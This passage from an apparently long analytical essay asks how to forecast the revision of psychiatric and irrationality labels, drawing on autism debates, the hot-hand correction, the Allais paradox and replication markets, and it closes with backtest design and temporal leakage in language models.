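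In *Our Motto*, ASAN answers that nobody is too disabled to be a self-advocate, and that even saying "No!" counts. Kapp (2023), in *Profound Concerns about “Profound Autism”*, adds that people who speak very little can communicate, especially with responsive partners, and that standard tests can miss their abilities. These are good reasons to ask such people more often and in better ways. But refusing a meal or a therapist doesn't show whether someone considers autism a disorder. Parents don't necessarily know their child's view either, and they don't all agree with NCSA. *Parent perspectives on services available to autistic children in Canada* suggests that more parents may be adopting neurodiversity ideas.

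The dispute intensified in 2025 and 2026. The Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, which advises the US government on autism research, didn't meet in 2025, although the law required it to, according to ASAN (2026). In January 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced all of its public members, and on 28 April the committee recommended that the government adopt the term "profound autism", Robin Respaut reported for Reuters. ASAN objected that the term divides people into those "too disabled" to live in the community and those not disabled enough to get help.

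The families' group was also dissatisfied. The committee had dropped low IQ as one way to qualify because tests may underestimate people who don't speak. NCSA (2026) replied that 42.7 percent of the children counted in an earlier federal study had met only the IQ criterion, and that a bad test should be replaced with a better one.

NCSA also appealed to a consensus of "137 experts" in favor of keeping the IQ criterion, but 137 was the number invited. *Developing a consensus research definition for profound autism* (Siegel, Lord and colleagues, 2026) reports 70 replies to the first survey and 78 to the second, in which 76 percent accepted the proposed definition. Only two of the 70 first-round respondents identified themselves as autistic, and seven as family members. The organizers also chose whom to invite, and one of them was Ursitti, whose alliance campaigns for the term. The result gives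 researchers a useful common definition, but it provides very little evidence of what autistic people want.

The number of people the families' groups speak for depends heavily on how profound autism is defined. In October the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the share of autistic eight-year-olds with profound autism at nearly 17 percent, down from 27 percent in 2023. The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026) attributes part of the drop to a stricter definition that also considers everyday skills.

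Experts are divided too. In August the psychologist Uta Frith argued that the autism spectrum had become so broad that it risked confusion and misdiagnosis, according to The National's *Has autism spectrum become too wide?* (2026). The National Autistic Society, a British charity, replied in *Our response to Professor Dame Uta Frith's new paper* (2026) that subtypes of autism have no clinical value at present.

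The two camps do agree that they should have a say. ASAN and the Profound Autism Alliance both signed a letter that the Autism Society (2026) published on 2 September. In it, they criticized the committee for approving its strategic plan when several members had received the last 4,100 pages of public comments only the day before. The American Psychiatric Association will have to choose between similar claims when it invites people with lived experience onto its committees.

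This dispute is about whether to divide the label, and both sides want to protect the services that depend on it, so it gives little reason to expect the diagnosis of autism to disappear. A value learner can believe the many articulate autistic adults who say they don't want a cure, but it can't assume that someone who has never been able to answer doesn't want one either.

### Learning to like what one can't escape

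Even when a whole group is content, a critic can object that its members have merely adjusted to their situation. The philosopher Jon Elster described such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preferences shrink to fit what he can have, without his deliberating or noticing. According to Elster, such preferences tend to reverse when the option comes within reach, whereas preferences formed through experience tend to last.

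Martha Nussbaum distrusts contentment as a measure of how well people live. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in a poor desert region of India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet didn't consider their situation unhealthy. After they learned of other possibilities through a government program, they began to demand better. A system that had learned their values before the program would have inferred that they didn't mind their conditions.

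People often use the same idea to explain why many disabled people say they are satisfied with their lives. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016) that this explanation can assume what it is meant to show. Someone who calls a deaf woman's satisfaction adaptive rather than correct has usually already decided that being deaf is worse than hearing. A psychiatrist in 1965 could have dismissed contented gay men in the same way.

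A similar argument continues over anorexia. Some ethicists say the illness creates "pathological values" that undermine a patient's ability to refuse treatment. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports critics' objection that clinicians sometimes reason in a circle by treating the anorexia itself as proof that the patient can't decide.

Barnes is right that the charge of adaptation needs independent support, but sometimes that support exists. Nussbaum could point to malnutrition that a doctor could measure, and to women who changed their minds once they knew more. Many people with anorexia reject their earlier values when they recover. The charge is much weaker against gay men, most of whom didn't start wanting to be heterosexual when they became freer to choose how to live.

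### Does the distress come from the condition?

Unhappiness can mislead as easily as contentment. If people with a condition are miserable, defenders of the label will count the misery as a symptom, as Charles Socarides did with his gay patients. Critics often blame society instead. *Gender Identity* asserts that trans people's suffering results from how others treat them and isn't inherent to them. Evidence can support or weaken this causal claim.

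For *Removing transgender identity from the classification of mental disorders* (2016), a field study for ICD-11, Rebeca Robles and colleagues interviewed 250 trans adults at a clinic in Mexico City about their adolescence. They asked about distress related to gender identity; problems at home, at school or work, and with other people; and any experience of rejection or violence. They then used regression to check which experiences were associated with distress and impairment after controlling for the others.

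Of the people studied, 83 percent remembered some distress. Rejection and violence strongly predicted both distress and impairment. Measures of gender incongruence itself, such as wanting a different body, predicted neither, except that people who had asked others to refer to them as a different gender had more trouble at school or work.

This supports the view that much of the distress came from other people, but it doesn't prove it. The participants were recalling events from years earlier, and unhappy people may remember more rejection. All the participants came from one clinic, and most were trans women. Because everyone in the study was trans, it compared people with more and less incongruence and had no group without it. The finding also doesn't show that acceptance would remove the wish for treatment, since about three quarters of the participants had taken hormones or had other treatment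 to change their bodies.

Even so, more studies like this would help a forecaster. If distress falls where rejection falls, a committee that requires distress for a diagnosis will have less reason to keep the label, but if distress stays the same in accepting families and countries, defenders of the label will have a stronger case.

### How much weight to give the labeled people's view

Before weighing a group's endorsement of its own condition, a forecaster should find out what the group is asking for, because a campaign for a label or for a different chapter of the manual is no evidence that the diagnosis will be deleted. Endorsement should also count for almost nothing when the condition involves an unwilling victim. Pedophiles campaigned openly for acceptance in the 1970s, and the diagnosis is still in both manuals. For other conditions, the weight given to endorsement should depend on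 three checks.

- **Timing.** Give most weight to what people say after recovery or between episodes. If the condition is lifelong, look for views that have lasted for years and through changes in circumstances.
- **Independence.** Discount an objection if the condition impairs the judgment behind it, but only on evidence other than the objection. The manic man's racehorses count as evidence, while his disagreement with his psychiatrist does not.
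- **Representativeness.** Estimate what share of the labeled people have given a view. Then work out the result twice, once as if all the silent people agreed with the speakers and once as if they all disagreed, as with the European patients who dropped out.

A view that passes all three tests should noticeably raise the probability of revision. If it fails on timing or independence, it should hardly change the estimate. If it fails only on representativeness, the forecaster should apply it to the people who have spoken and leave the estimate for the others unchanged. Nobody appears to have measured how often labels that lasted faced objections of this quality, so the forecaster still has to judge how large each adjustment should be.

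In 1970, Kameny's objection would have done well on timing, since he and his allies had held it for years despite considerable hostility, and on independence, because Evelyn Hooker's tests had found no more disturbance in gay men than in other men. It would have done badly on representativeness, because most gay people were keeping quiet and nobody could have said what a fair sample of them thought.

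## Judgments of irrationality and how they get overturned

A basketball coach tells her team to pass to a player who has just made three shots in a row. Psychologists long treated this as a textbook mistake because they thought a player on a streak was no more likely than usual to score. The coach's belief harms nobody against their will, and nobody finds it revolting. The same is true of almost everything researchers call a fallacy or a bias, including loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Harmlessness and a lack of disgust are about as common among the labels that are overturned as among those that last, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1 and a forecaster needs other signs.

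Calling a choice irrational requires a finding about what people do or believe and a standard for what they should do or believe instead. The judgment can be overturned because better data or a corrected analysis shows that people don't make the reported error, or because the standard doesn't fit the situation.

No committee votes on fallacies the way the American Psychiatric Association votes on diagnoses, so forecasters have to specify another way to decide whether a judgment of irrationality has been revised. They could predict whether a large replication will find a reported effect by a given date, or whether most decision researchers in a specified survey will still call a particular choice a mistake.

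### The hot hand

Nearly all players, coaches and fans believe that a shooter can get "hot". Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested this belief in *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985). Defenders in professional games may guard a hot player more closely, so the central test was an experiment. They had 26 players from Cornell University's teams shoot from a distance at which each should make about half their shots. Most took 100 shots.

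The basketball players in the study made 49 percent of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45 percent after three or more misses in a row. The researchers couldn't distinguish the gap from chance, and they called belief in the hot hand a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

Professional players and coaches never accepted that the hot hand was an illusion. The researchers explained that people see streaks in random sequences, so no amount of watching basketball would correct them. This made the objections of the people who knew the game best look like further evidence of the illusion, much as psychiatrists had once counted a patient's refusal of treatment as a symptom.

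The test assumed that a player with a constant 50 percent chance should make half of the shots that follow a streak. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that this is wrong, and three flips of a fair coin show why. Suppose someone flips the coin three times and records the share of heads among the flips that immediately follow a head. The eight possible sequences are equally likely.

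| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of those that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | none to count |
| TTH | 0 | none to count |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | ½ |
| HHH | 2 | 1 |

Six of the sequences give a share, and the average share is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + ½ + 1) ÷ 6 = 5/12,

or about 42 percent.

The coin is still fair, and four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads. The bias comes from averaging over sequences instead of flips. HHH has two heads that follow a head and HTT has only one tail that follows a head, but both sequences count equally in the average. Heads that follow heads tend to bunch together in the same sequence, so each one carries less weight.

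Gilovich and his colleagues did the same thing with players in place of sequences. They calculated each player's shooting percentage after a streak and then compared the averages. Pooling everyone's shots would have caused a different problem, because good shooters have more streaks of hits and would dominate the shots taken after those streaks.

The bias shrinks slowly as sequences get longer and grows with the length of the streak. A player who takes 100 shots, each with a 50 percent chance of going in, will on average show a hit rate of only about 35 percent after five straight hits. For streaks of three, the expected rate is below 50 percent after hits and above it after misses, so this player should appear to shoot about 8 points worse after hits than after misses, whereas the Cornell players shot slightly better after hits.

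### What the correction changed

When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each Cornell player's figures, the average difference between shooting percentage after three hits and after three misses rose from 3 percentage points to 13. For comparison, the difference between the best and the median three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points. Of the 25 players with enough streaks to compare, 19 shot better after hits, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them.

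They checked this by comparing the real order of each player's hits and misses with every possible order to see how unusual it was. This method avoids the bias, which affects the rearranged sequences as much as the real one. The result was about the same.

Other researchers had replicated the original study and confirmed its conclusion, but they made the same mistake. One replication used Olympic-level players who took only 40 shots each, which makes the bias much larger, about 20 points. Correcting for it changes the reported gap from −2 points to roughly +18. Miller and Sanjurjo also collected 28 years of data from the NBA's three-point contest, where an earlier analysis had found no hot hand, and estimated a gap of 8 points. Two smaller groups of shooters, with many more shots per player, had gaps of 7 and 4 points.

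These estimates leave the size of the effect uncertain. The standard error of the Cornell figure was 4.7 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 22 points. Some individual results rest on very few shots. One man took only three shots after a streak of three hits, and missed them all. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) aims to measure the remaining uncertainty in the shooting experiments.

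That paper also defines the fallacy differently, as *overestimating* how much a streak reveals about the next shot. By this definition, the coach could still commit the fallacy even if the hot hand is real, because she may believe the effect is three times as large as it is. Miller and Sanjurjo accept that players and coaches may see hot hands that aren't there, or respond too strongly to real ones, but they think the evidence for this is weak. In the original betting task, shooters did about 7 points better when bettors had predicted a hit. In another experiment, semi-professional players who hadn't watched the session ranked their teammates by how much each improved after three hits, and the rankings correlated at about 0.6 with the actual improvements.

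The claim that any belief in a hot hand is an illusion appears to have been refuted, but whether people believe in it too strongly is still unresolved. Critics have done the equivalent of narrowing a diagnosis, and it took them 33 years. The correction needed no new data and only mathematics that was available in 1985. Running the test on simulated coin flips would have shown that something was wrong.

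### A standard that assumed too much

Sometimes researchers describe people's behavior accurately, and the dispute is over whether it is irrational. Economists have usually held that a rational person discounts the future at a constant rate, so that each extra month of waiting lowers the value of a reward by the same percentage. In experiments, people tend to discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Someone may prefer $100 today to $106 in a month, but prefer $106 in 13 months to $100 in 12. This pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, looks inconsistent because the extra wait is one month in both cases.

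One reason to discount a future reward is that it may never arrive. As Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains, a reward with a 60 percent chance of arriving should be worth 60 percent as much as the same reward now. Call the risk of losing it in each short period the hazard rate, λ. If λ is constant and known, the chance that the reward survives a delay of *t* is

e^(−λ*t*),

which gives the constant discount rate that economists recommend.

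But people rarely know the hazard rate. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this changes the answer. Suppose a person thinks low hazard rates are more likely than high ones, following an exponential distribution with an average of *k*. To find the reward's chance of surviving, she has to average over all the rates it might have:

∫ (1/*k*) e^(−λ/*k*) e^(−λ*t*) dλ = 1/(1 + *kt*), with λ running from zero to infinity.

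This is the hyperbolic curve. With an average hazard of 0.1 a month, the first month of waiting lowers the reward's value by 9 percent, but the thirteenth lowers it by only 4 percent, because a reward that has lasted a year is probably one of the safe ones. This person should therefore prefer $100 today to $106 in a month, but $106 in 13 months to $100 in 12. Her choices looked inconsistent only because they were judged by a standard meant for someone who knows the hazard rate.

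The argument doesn't justify everything that economists call steep discounting. Suppose twelve months pass and both offers still stand. She has now learned that the hazard is probably low, and the same calculation gives a discount of 4 percent for one more month, so she should wait for the $106 as she planned. If she takes the $100 instead, uncertainty about the original hazard doesn't explain her choice. The calculation therefore justifies the pattern in what people say today about different dates, but not abandoning the plan later.

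Sozou's result also shows only that a sensible person *could* discount this way, and real people may do it for worse reasons. An experimenter could test this by varying how much people trust the promise of payment. If they discount just as steeply when the money is visibly guaranteed, the defense is much weaker.

A value learner applying the old standard would treat both the stated preference and the broken plan as mistakes. If it overruled the preference, it could commit someone to waiting for a reward she had good reason to think might vanish.

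### When people hear the argument and keep their choice

The views of people given a psychiatric label count most when those people have had time to reflect. For a label like "irrational", the nearest equivalent is what people do after someone explains their supposed mistake. People who correct their choice agree with the label, but if they understand the explanation and stand by their choice, the researchers may be wrong.

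The best-known test involves the Allais paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, and two separate choices:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice: B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice: C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Second choice: D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

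Many people choose A, because it is certain, and then D, because its chance of winning is almost as good as C's and the prize is much larger. This breaks the sure-thing principle, that people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they take. In both choices, tickets 12–100 make no difference. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who picks A should also pick C.

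The statistician Leonard Savage had made the principle a foundation of his theory of rational choice, but he picked A and D himself when Allais showed him the problem. On reflection he changed his mind and said he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answer was reasonable for a prudent person.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) tried to find out whether ordinary people would side with Allais or Savage. They gave 29 people a version of the problem, showed them an argument against the way they had chosen, and let them choose again. The second time, 17 of the 29 still gave Allais's pattern of answers. In a follow-up, other people rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to prefer Allais's argument but then chose as Savage would have wanted. Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile the two results.

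The sample was small and the payments were hypothetical. Economists in Germany later repeated the main test with 147 people and real payments. The share who violated the principle was about 41 percent both before and after the arguments, because similar numbers of people switched in each direction: 32 of the 60 people who had violated the principle switched to Savage's position, and 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to Allais's. If the A and D pattern were a simple mistake that explanation could correct, the overall rate should have fallen.

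### Which rules do people want to follow?

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly students, six axioms, rules that theorists treat as requirements of rational choice. For each one, participants decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, with money at stake. About 85 percent wanted the rules. Only about 10 percent wanted deliberately absurd opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", so participants weren't simply agreeing to everything.

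The students then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Those who had asked for a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed the students each conflict between a rule they had wanted and a choice they had made, and let them change the choice, drop the rule or keep both.

| Rule | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
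|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you rejected changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: replacing one shared part with another changes nothing | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing both options with the same third lottery changes nothing | 34% | 16% | 47% |
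| Dominance: take the lottery with better odds at every prize level | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Absurd opposites | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people changed something without simply keeping either the rule or the choice. Overall, they changed the choice more than three times as often as they gave up the rule, which supports Savage. But the results differed greatly between rules. Independence and branch independence are the closest to the sure-thing principle, and people were much less willing to change their choices to follow independence than to follow transitivity.

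A follow-up with 500 people online, which focused on independence, was less encouraging. People changed 31 percent of the choices that conflicted with independence and dropped the rule in 24 percent of cases. For the opposite rule, which is absurd, the figures were 31 and 22 percent. If people are as willing to change a choice to satisfy a senseless rule as a sensible one, changing it isn't good evidence that they accept the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute part of the difference from the laboratory results to lower attention online.

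Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Consistency was among the four rules without such evidence, despite its high figure in the table.

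A person who leaves a conflict unresolved hasn't necessarily rejected the rule. People left about half of the dominance violations unresolved, even though dominance was the most popular of the six rules and it is hard to think of a good reason to want worse odds. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. Some may also have been tired. In a version of the experiment that charged $1 for choosing without a rule, people left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given rule and 65 percent the last time.

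A forecaster should therefore count people's persistence in a choice as a sign that the judgment against it is fragile only when they can explain the argument they are rejecting. On present evidence, a value learner can fairly safely treat a violation of transitivity as a slip, since most people fix it when they notice. It has much less reason to correct someone who chooses A and D. These conclusions depend on very little research, as *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on the question since 2010.

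### Betting on which findings will fail

Many judgments of irrationality depend on a single reported effect, such as people responding to something that shouldn't matter. If the effect disappears in a new sample, a value learner that corrects for it is correcting a mistake people don't make. People can predict reasonably well which effects will fail to replicate.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the largest test so far, SCORE, which involved 865 researchers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports SCORE's attempts to repeat 274 findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49 percent of the papers held up by the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, even though nearly all the replications were large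 enough to detect an effect of the original size.

As with diagnoses, the replication rate depends on the definition of replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* compares thirteen ways of deciding whether a finding has replicated, which give success rates from 29 to 75 percent. The papers tested come from fields as varied as criminology and marketing, so 49 percent isn't a base rate for claims about irrationality specifically.

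SCORE also asked people to predict the results. One team used a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, so the price can be read as a probability. Another had small groups discuss each finding and then give estimates. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the market was right 78 percent of the time and the discussion groups 76 percent. Each figure uses the accuracy measure on which that method scored highest, but guessing would have scored about 50 percent. None of three automated methods predicted consistently well. The program began in 2019, so their results are weak evidence about newer AI systems.

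If forecasters are right about 77 percent of the time both for findings that hold up and for findings that don't, a prediction of failure has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 (0.77 ÷ 0.23). That would make it a useful sign that a finding won't hold up, and one of the few signs with a numerical estimate.

A market on replication would not have helped with the hot hand. A trader who bet in 2002 that the basketball result would replicate would have won in 2003, when other researchers applied the same faulty test to the three-point contest and also found no hot hand. Nor would a market have anticipated Sozou's argument, because he accepted the experimental findings on how people discount. SCORE's other results suggest a similar limit. The Center for Open Science notes that different checks on a finding's credibility are only weakly related, so passing one is a poor guarantee of passing another.

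### Warning signs for an irrationality label

Apart from the rough figure for replication forecasts, these signs have no measured likelihood ratios. A forecaster should raise the probability that a label will fall, or at least narrow, when:

- Nobody has tried the test on artificial data where the right answer is known.
- Every replication copies the original analysis. Ten studies that share one statistical error are little better than one.
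- Other researchers can't get the raw data. SCORE found data available for only 24 percent of the 600 papers it checked. Missing data should increase doubt about the finding, but they may also delay the correction, so this sign is more useful for long forecasts than for short ones.
- Experienced people with something to lose keep disagreeing, and the label's defenders treat the disagreement as part of the bias. Compulsive gamblers also disagree, so the forecaster should check whether the objectors' predictions come true, as the semi-professional players' rankings did.
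- The standard assumes that people know something they couldn't know, or that they trust an experimenter's promise completely.
- People who can restate the argument against their choice still make it. If most of them correct the choice instead, the forecaster should lower the probability.
- A prediction market or a panel of specialists expects the effect to disappear in a larger study. This applies only when the label depends on that effect, and not when the dispute is about the standard.

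## Combining the signs into a probability and testing it on the past

In 1970 the diagnosis of homosexuality showed several signs that it might be revised: homosexuality harmed nobody else, it revolted many people, and it had articulate defenders among those diagnosed. A forecaster has to combine such signs into a single probability. The easiest method, raising the estimate for each sign in turn, overcounts the evidence when the signs tend to occur together.

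### A manual with a hundred labels

A hypothetical manual contains 100 labels, and its publisher later revises 10 of them. All the figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Sign | Revised labels (of 10) | Lasting labels (of 90) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm to others | 9 | 80 | 1.01 |
| Case rests on disgust | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Labeled people reject it | 8 | 12 | 6 |
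| All three together | 6 | 3 | 18 |

The likelihood ratio for disgust is 7/10 divided by 9/90, which is 7. The other rows work the same way.

Harmlessness barely helps to predict revision, because it is almost as common among the labels that lasted (80 of 90) as among those that were revised (nine of ten). A harmless label has 9 chances in 89 of revision, or about 10 percent, which is what the forecaster would have estimated without knowing that it was harmless. Someone who studied only the revised labels would miss this and think harmlessness was the best sign.

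Disgust and rejection are less common among the reversals but much more informative. The publisher revises seven of the 16 labels whose case rests on disgust (44 percent) and eight of the 20 that the labeled people reject (40 percent).

### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

Bayes' rule says how to update on a sign: multiply the odds of revision by the sign's likelihood ratio. Here the odds start at 10 to 90, or 1/9. A forecaster who multiplies by all three ratios gets

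1/9 × 1.01 × 7 × 6 ≈ 4.7.

Odds of 4.7 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4.7/5.7, or about 83 percent.

In the table, the publisher revises six of the nine labels that have all three signs, so the true probability is 67 percent, which differs from the earlier answer.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent within each group. Among lasting labels, for example, people would be just as likely to reject a label that rests on disgust as one that doesn't. If the signs were independent, only about one of the 90 lasting labels would have all three, but three do. Such overlap is likely in real life too, since people who disgust their neighbors have more reason than most to resent an official statement that something is wrong with them.

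The correct calculation measures what the other two signs add once the forecaster knows about the disgust. Six of the seven revised labels that rest on disgust also have the other two signs, compared with three of the nine such labels that lasted. The ratio of 6/7 to 3/9 is about 2.6, so harmlessness and rejection together multiply the odds by about 2.6, although rejection alone seemed to multiply them by 6. Multiplying the 7 for disgust by 2.6 gives 18, as in the bottom row, and odds of 18/9, or 2 to 1, give a probability of 67 percent.

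Even the 67 percent is uncertain, because it comes from only nine labels. If they were a random sample from a larger collection, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 93 percent. Three signs that are each present or absent can combine in eight ways, and ten revised labels are far too few to estimate a probability for each combination. Researchers can instead fit a logistic regression, which estimates a weight for each sign while taking account of the others. With so few reversals, those weights will also be uncertain, so a cautious forecaster would give the strongest sign its full weight and give overlapping signs less.

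The invented manual also overstates how often revisions happen. If the forecaster starts from the real rate of about 1 percent per edition, the same combined ratio of 18 raises the probability to only 15 percent. Wrongly multiplying the separate ratios gives 30 percent. Either way, a label with all three signs would probably survive the next edition.

### Designing a fair backtest

Researchers can measure the ratios by choosing a past date, making forecasts using only what people could have read then, and checking the forecasts against what happened. Most of the work is excluding what people have learned since.

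1. **Fix the question.** Choose a date, such as 1 January 1970, a deadline, and a definition of withdrawal, and write them down before reading about any particular label.
2. **List every label in force on that date.** For 1970 this could mean the whole of the 1968 DSM, including the entries nobody remembers.
3. **Collect texts published by then, using the same search rules for every label.** Campaigns that won have better archives than campaigns that failed, so a researcher who just gathers what is easy to find will discover more protest against the labels that fell.
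4. **Hide the outcomes from the coders.** A colleague can replace each condition's name with a code before two coders mark the signs. The coders then guess which condition they were reading about, so that the researchers can check whether the results depend on the ones they recognized.
5. **Estimate the ratios on one manual and test them on a later one.** Ratios fitted and tested on the same labels will look better than they are.
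6. **Score the probabilities, and compare them with those of a forecaster who knew only the base rate.**

The comparison in the last step matters because bad forecasters can score well when the events they forecast are rare. Four forecasters would have these Brier scores (average squared errors) on the invented manual.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0% for every label | 0.100 |
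| 10% for every label | 0.090 |
| 83% for the nine labels with all three signs, 4% for the rest | 0.061 |
| 67% for the nine labels with all three signs, 4% for the rest | 0.058 |

The signs improve on the base rate by about a third. Claiming 83 percent instead of 67 worsens the overall result very little, because the exaggeration affects only nine labels. A backtest should therefore also report how many of the labels given a probability of around 80 percent were withdrawn, which would show the overconfidence directly.

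The 1994 DSM lost only two of its 172 disorders in the next edition, so a forecaster who had given every disorder no chance of elimination would have had a Brier score of 0.012. That is close to the perfect score of 0, even though the forecast doesn't identify which disorders were more likely to be eliminated.

Two eliminations are also far too few to estimate anything from. At that rate, finding ten would require about 860 labels, or five manuals of that size. Researchers could pool the DSM with the ICD and older national classifications, but successive editions repeat most of their entries and editors copy from other manuals, so the pooled labels would provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Counting sharp narrowings as well would add cases but answer a slightly different question.

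The test should exclude homosexuality, because that case suggested the three signs and a method built on them will almost certainly flag it. Signs that predict revision only when homosexuality is in the data don't work as predictors.

### Coders who already know what happened

Replacing the name of a condition won't hide it from many coders. Anyone who reads what a psychiatrist wrote in 1965 about men who prefer men will recognize homosexuality and know that it is no longer classified as a disorder. That knowledge may make the old arguments seem weaker to a coder than they would have seemed to a careful reader at the time.

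Large language models could code thousands of pages under one set of instructions, but they have the same problem, since their training text describes what happened afterward. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models instructed to forget events with models that had no information about them, and concluded that the instruction can't substitute for real ignorance. In one example, a model told to reason as of January 2023 still drew on Joe Biden's later withdrawal from the presidential race. *OracleProto* (2026) also warns that a developer's stated cutoff date doesn't guarantee the absence of later information.

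A common check compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, it is presumably remembering them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. It scored five leading models only on questions whose answers emerged at least 30 days after the cutoff, so none of the models could have memorized them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions and failed the check. Models legitimately have more information about the period close to their cutoff, which can produce the same accuracy gap as memorization. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of ordinary backtest data can distinguish the two causes.

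Even a small leak can also distort the test substantially. Suppose a forecaster with no knowledge of the outcome would have given a label a 20 percent chance of withdrawal, and the label was later withdrawn. The squared error is 0.8², or 0.64. If a model's partial memory of the outcome moves that forecast halfway to the truth, to 60 percent, the squared error drops by three quarters, to 0.16. In general, if memory moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth, it removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error, so even *w* = 0.3 removes about half.

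On this account, leakage is greatest where the outcome surprised people at the time and later writers covered it heavily. The removal of homosexuality as a diagnosis meets both conditions, as do most of the famous reversals. Memory of the outcomes would therefore inflate a modern model's score most on the cases that a backtest of labels is meant to explain, and hardly at all on the obscure labels that were not revised.

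Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure the inflation. One is to check for a sudden jump in a model's errors at its training cutoff, since memorization stops there while real forecasting skill should change only gradually. This is little use for diagnoses, because few revisions fall near any modern model's cutoff. The other is to compare the model with a clean one, meaning one known not to have been trained on data from the period in question. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses this second method to test how well language models forecast from central banks' statements. It finds that modern models have memorized outcomes that the clean ones cannot have seen in training, but leaves open whether larger models memorize more than small ones.

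### Models trained only on old text

A historical backtest needs a model trained only on text from before the outcome. Several groups have built such models since 2025. The best known is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

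Talkie still picked up some later knowledge. When its developers asked about 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president and listed New Deal laws. It also has some information about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Such knowledge can get in when library records carry the wrong date or old books include modern introductions or footnotes. The conversational training was another source, because the developers used a current AI model, Claude, to grade talkie's answers. Levine and his coauthors say that this inevitably makes its behavior less true to the period. An earlier version answered in listicles after this training.

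In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913, with stricter controls. In its conversational training, each answer could use only words from a source document from before the cutoff and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They then asked it and several similar models about more than 1,700 historical events.

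| Model | Events before the cutoff: correct | Events after the cutoff: correct |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version (1930) | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, larger training set (1913) | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 (1900) | 5.6% | 0.0% |

To count as correct here, an answer had to give the right year and some real information about the event. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, talkie answered correctly for 53.3 percent of the earlier events and 0.9 percent of the later ones, and TypewriterLM did so for 20.3 percent and 0.6 percent.

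The right-hand column is weak evidence against leakage, because TypewriterLM could correctly describe only about one in sixteen of the events it should have read about, and so would also fail to describe most events that had leaked. Luo and colleagues traced two of its slips, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that a library had filed under the year of their first volume.

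Luo and colleagues warn that social attitudes from after 1913 may have leaked into the model without their tests detecting it, since values are harder to check than facts and have no correct answer to look up. This leak matters most in a backtest of labels because the coder has to judge whether an argument states a real harm or only revulsion. A model with a trace of modern attitudes could err toward the eventual outcome even if it had no information about events after 1913.

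The clean models may also be too weak for the job. On a test of harder school science questions, most with four options, TypewriterLM's base version scored 27.9 percent and talkie's scored 35.6, while guessing would give about 25. Neither seems likely to manage a detailed guide to coding psychiatric arguments. Size should help, since *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models with strict cutoffs come much closer to the performance of unrestricted ones.

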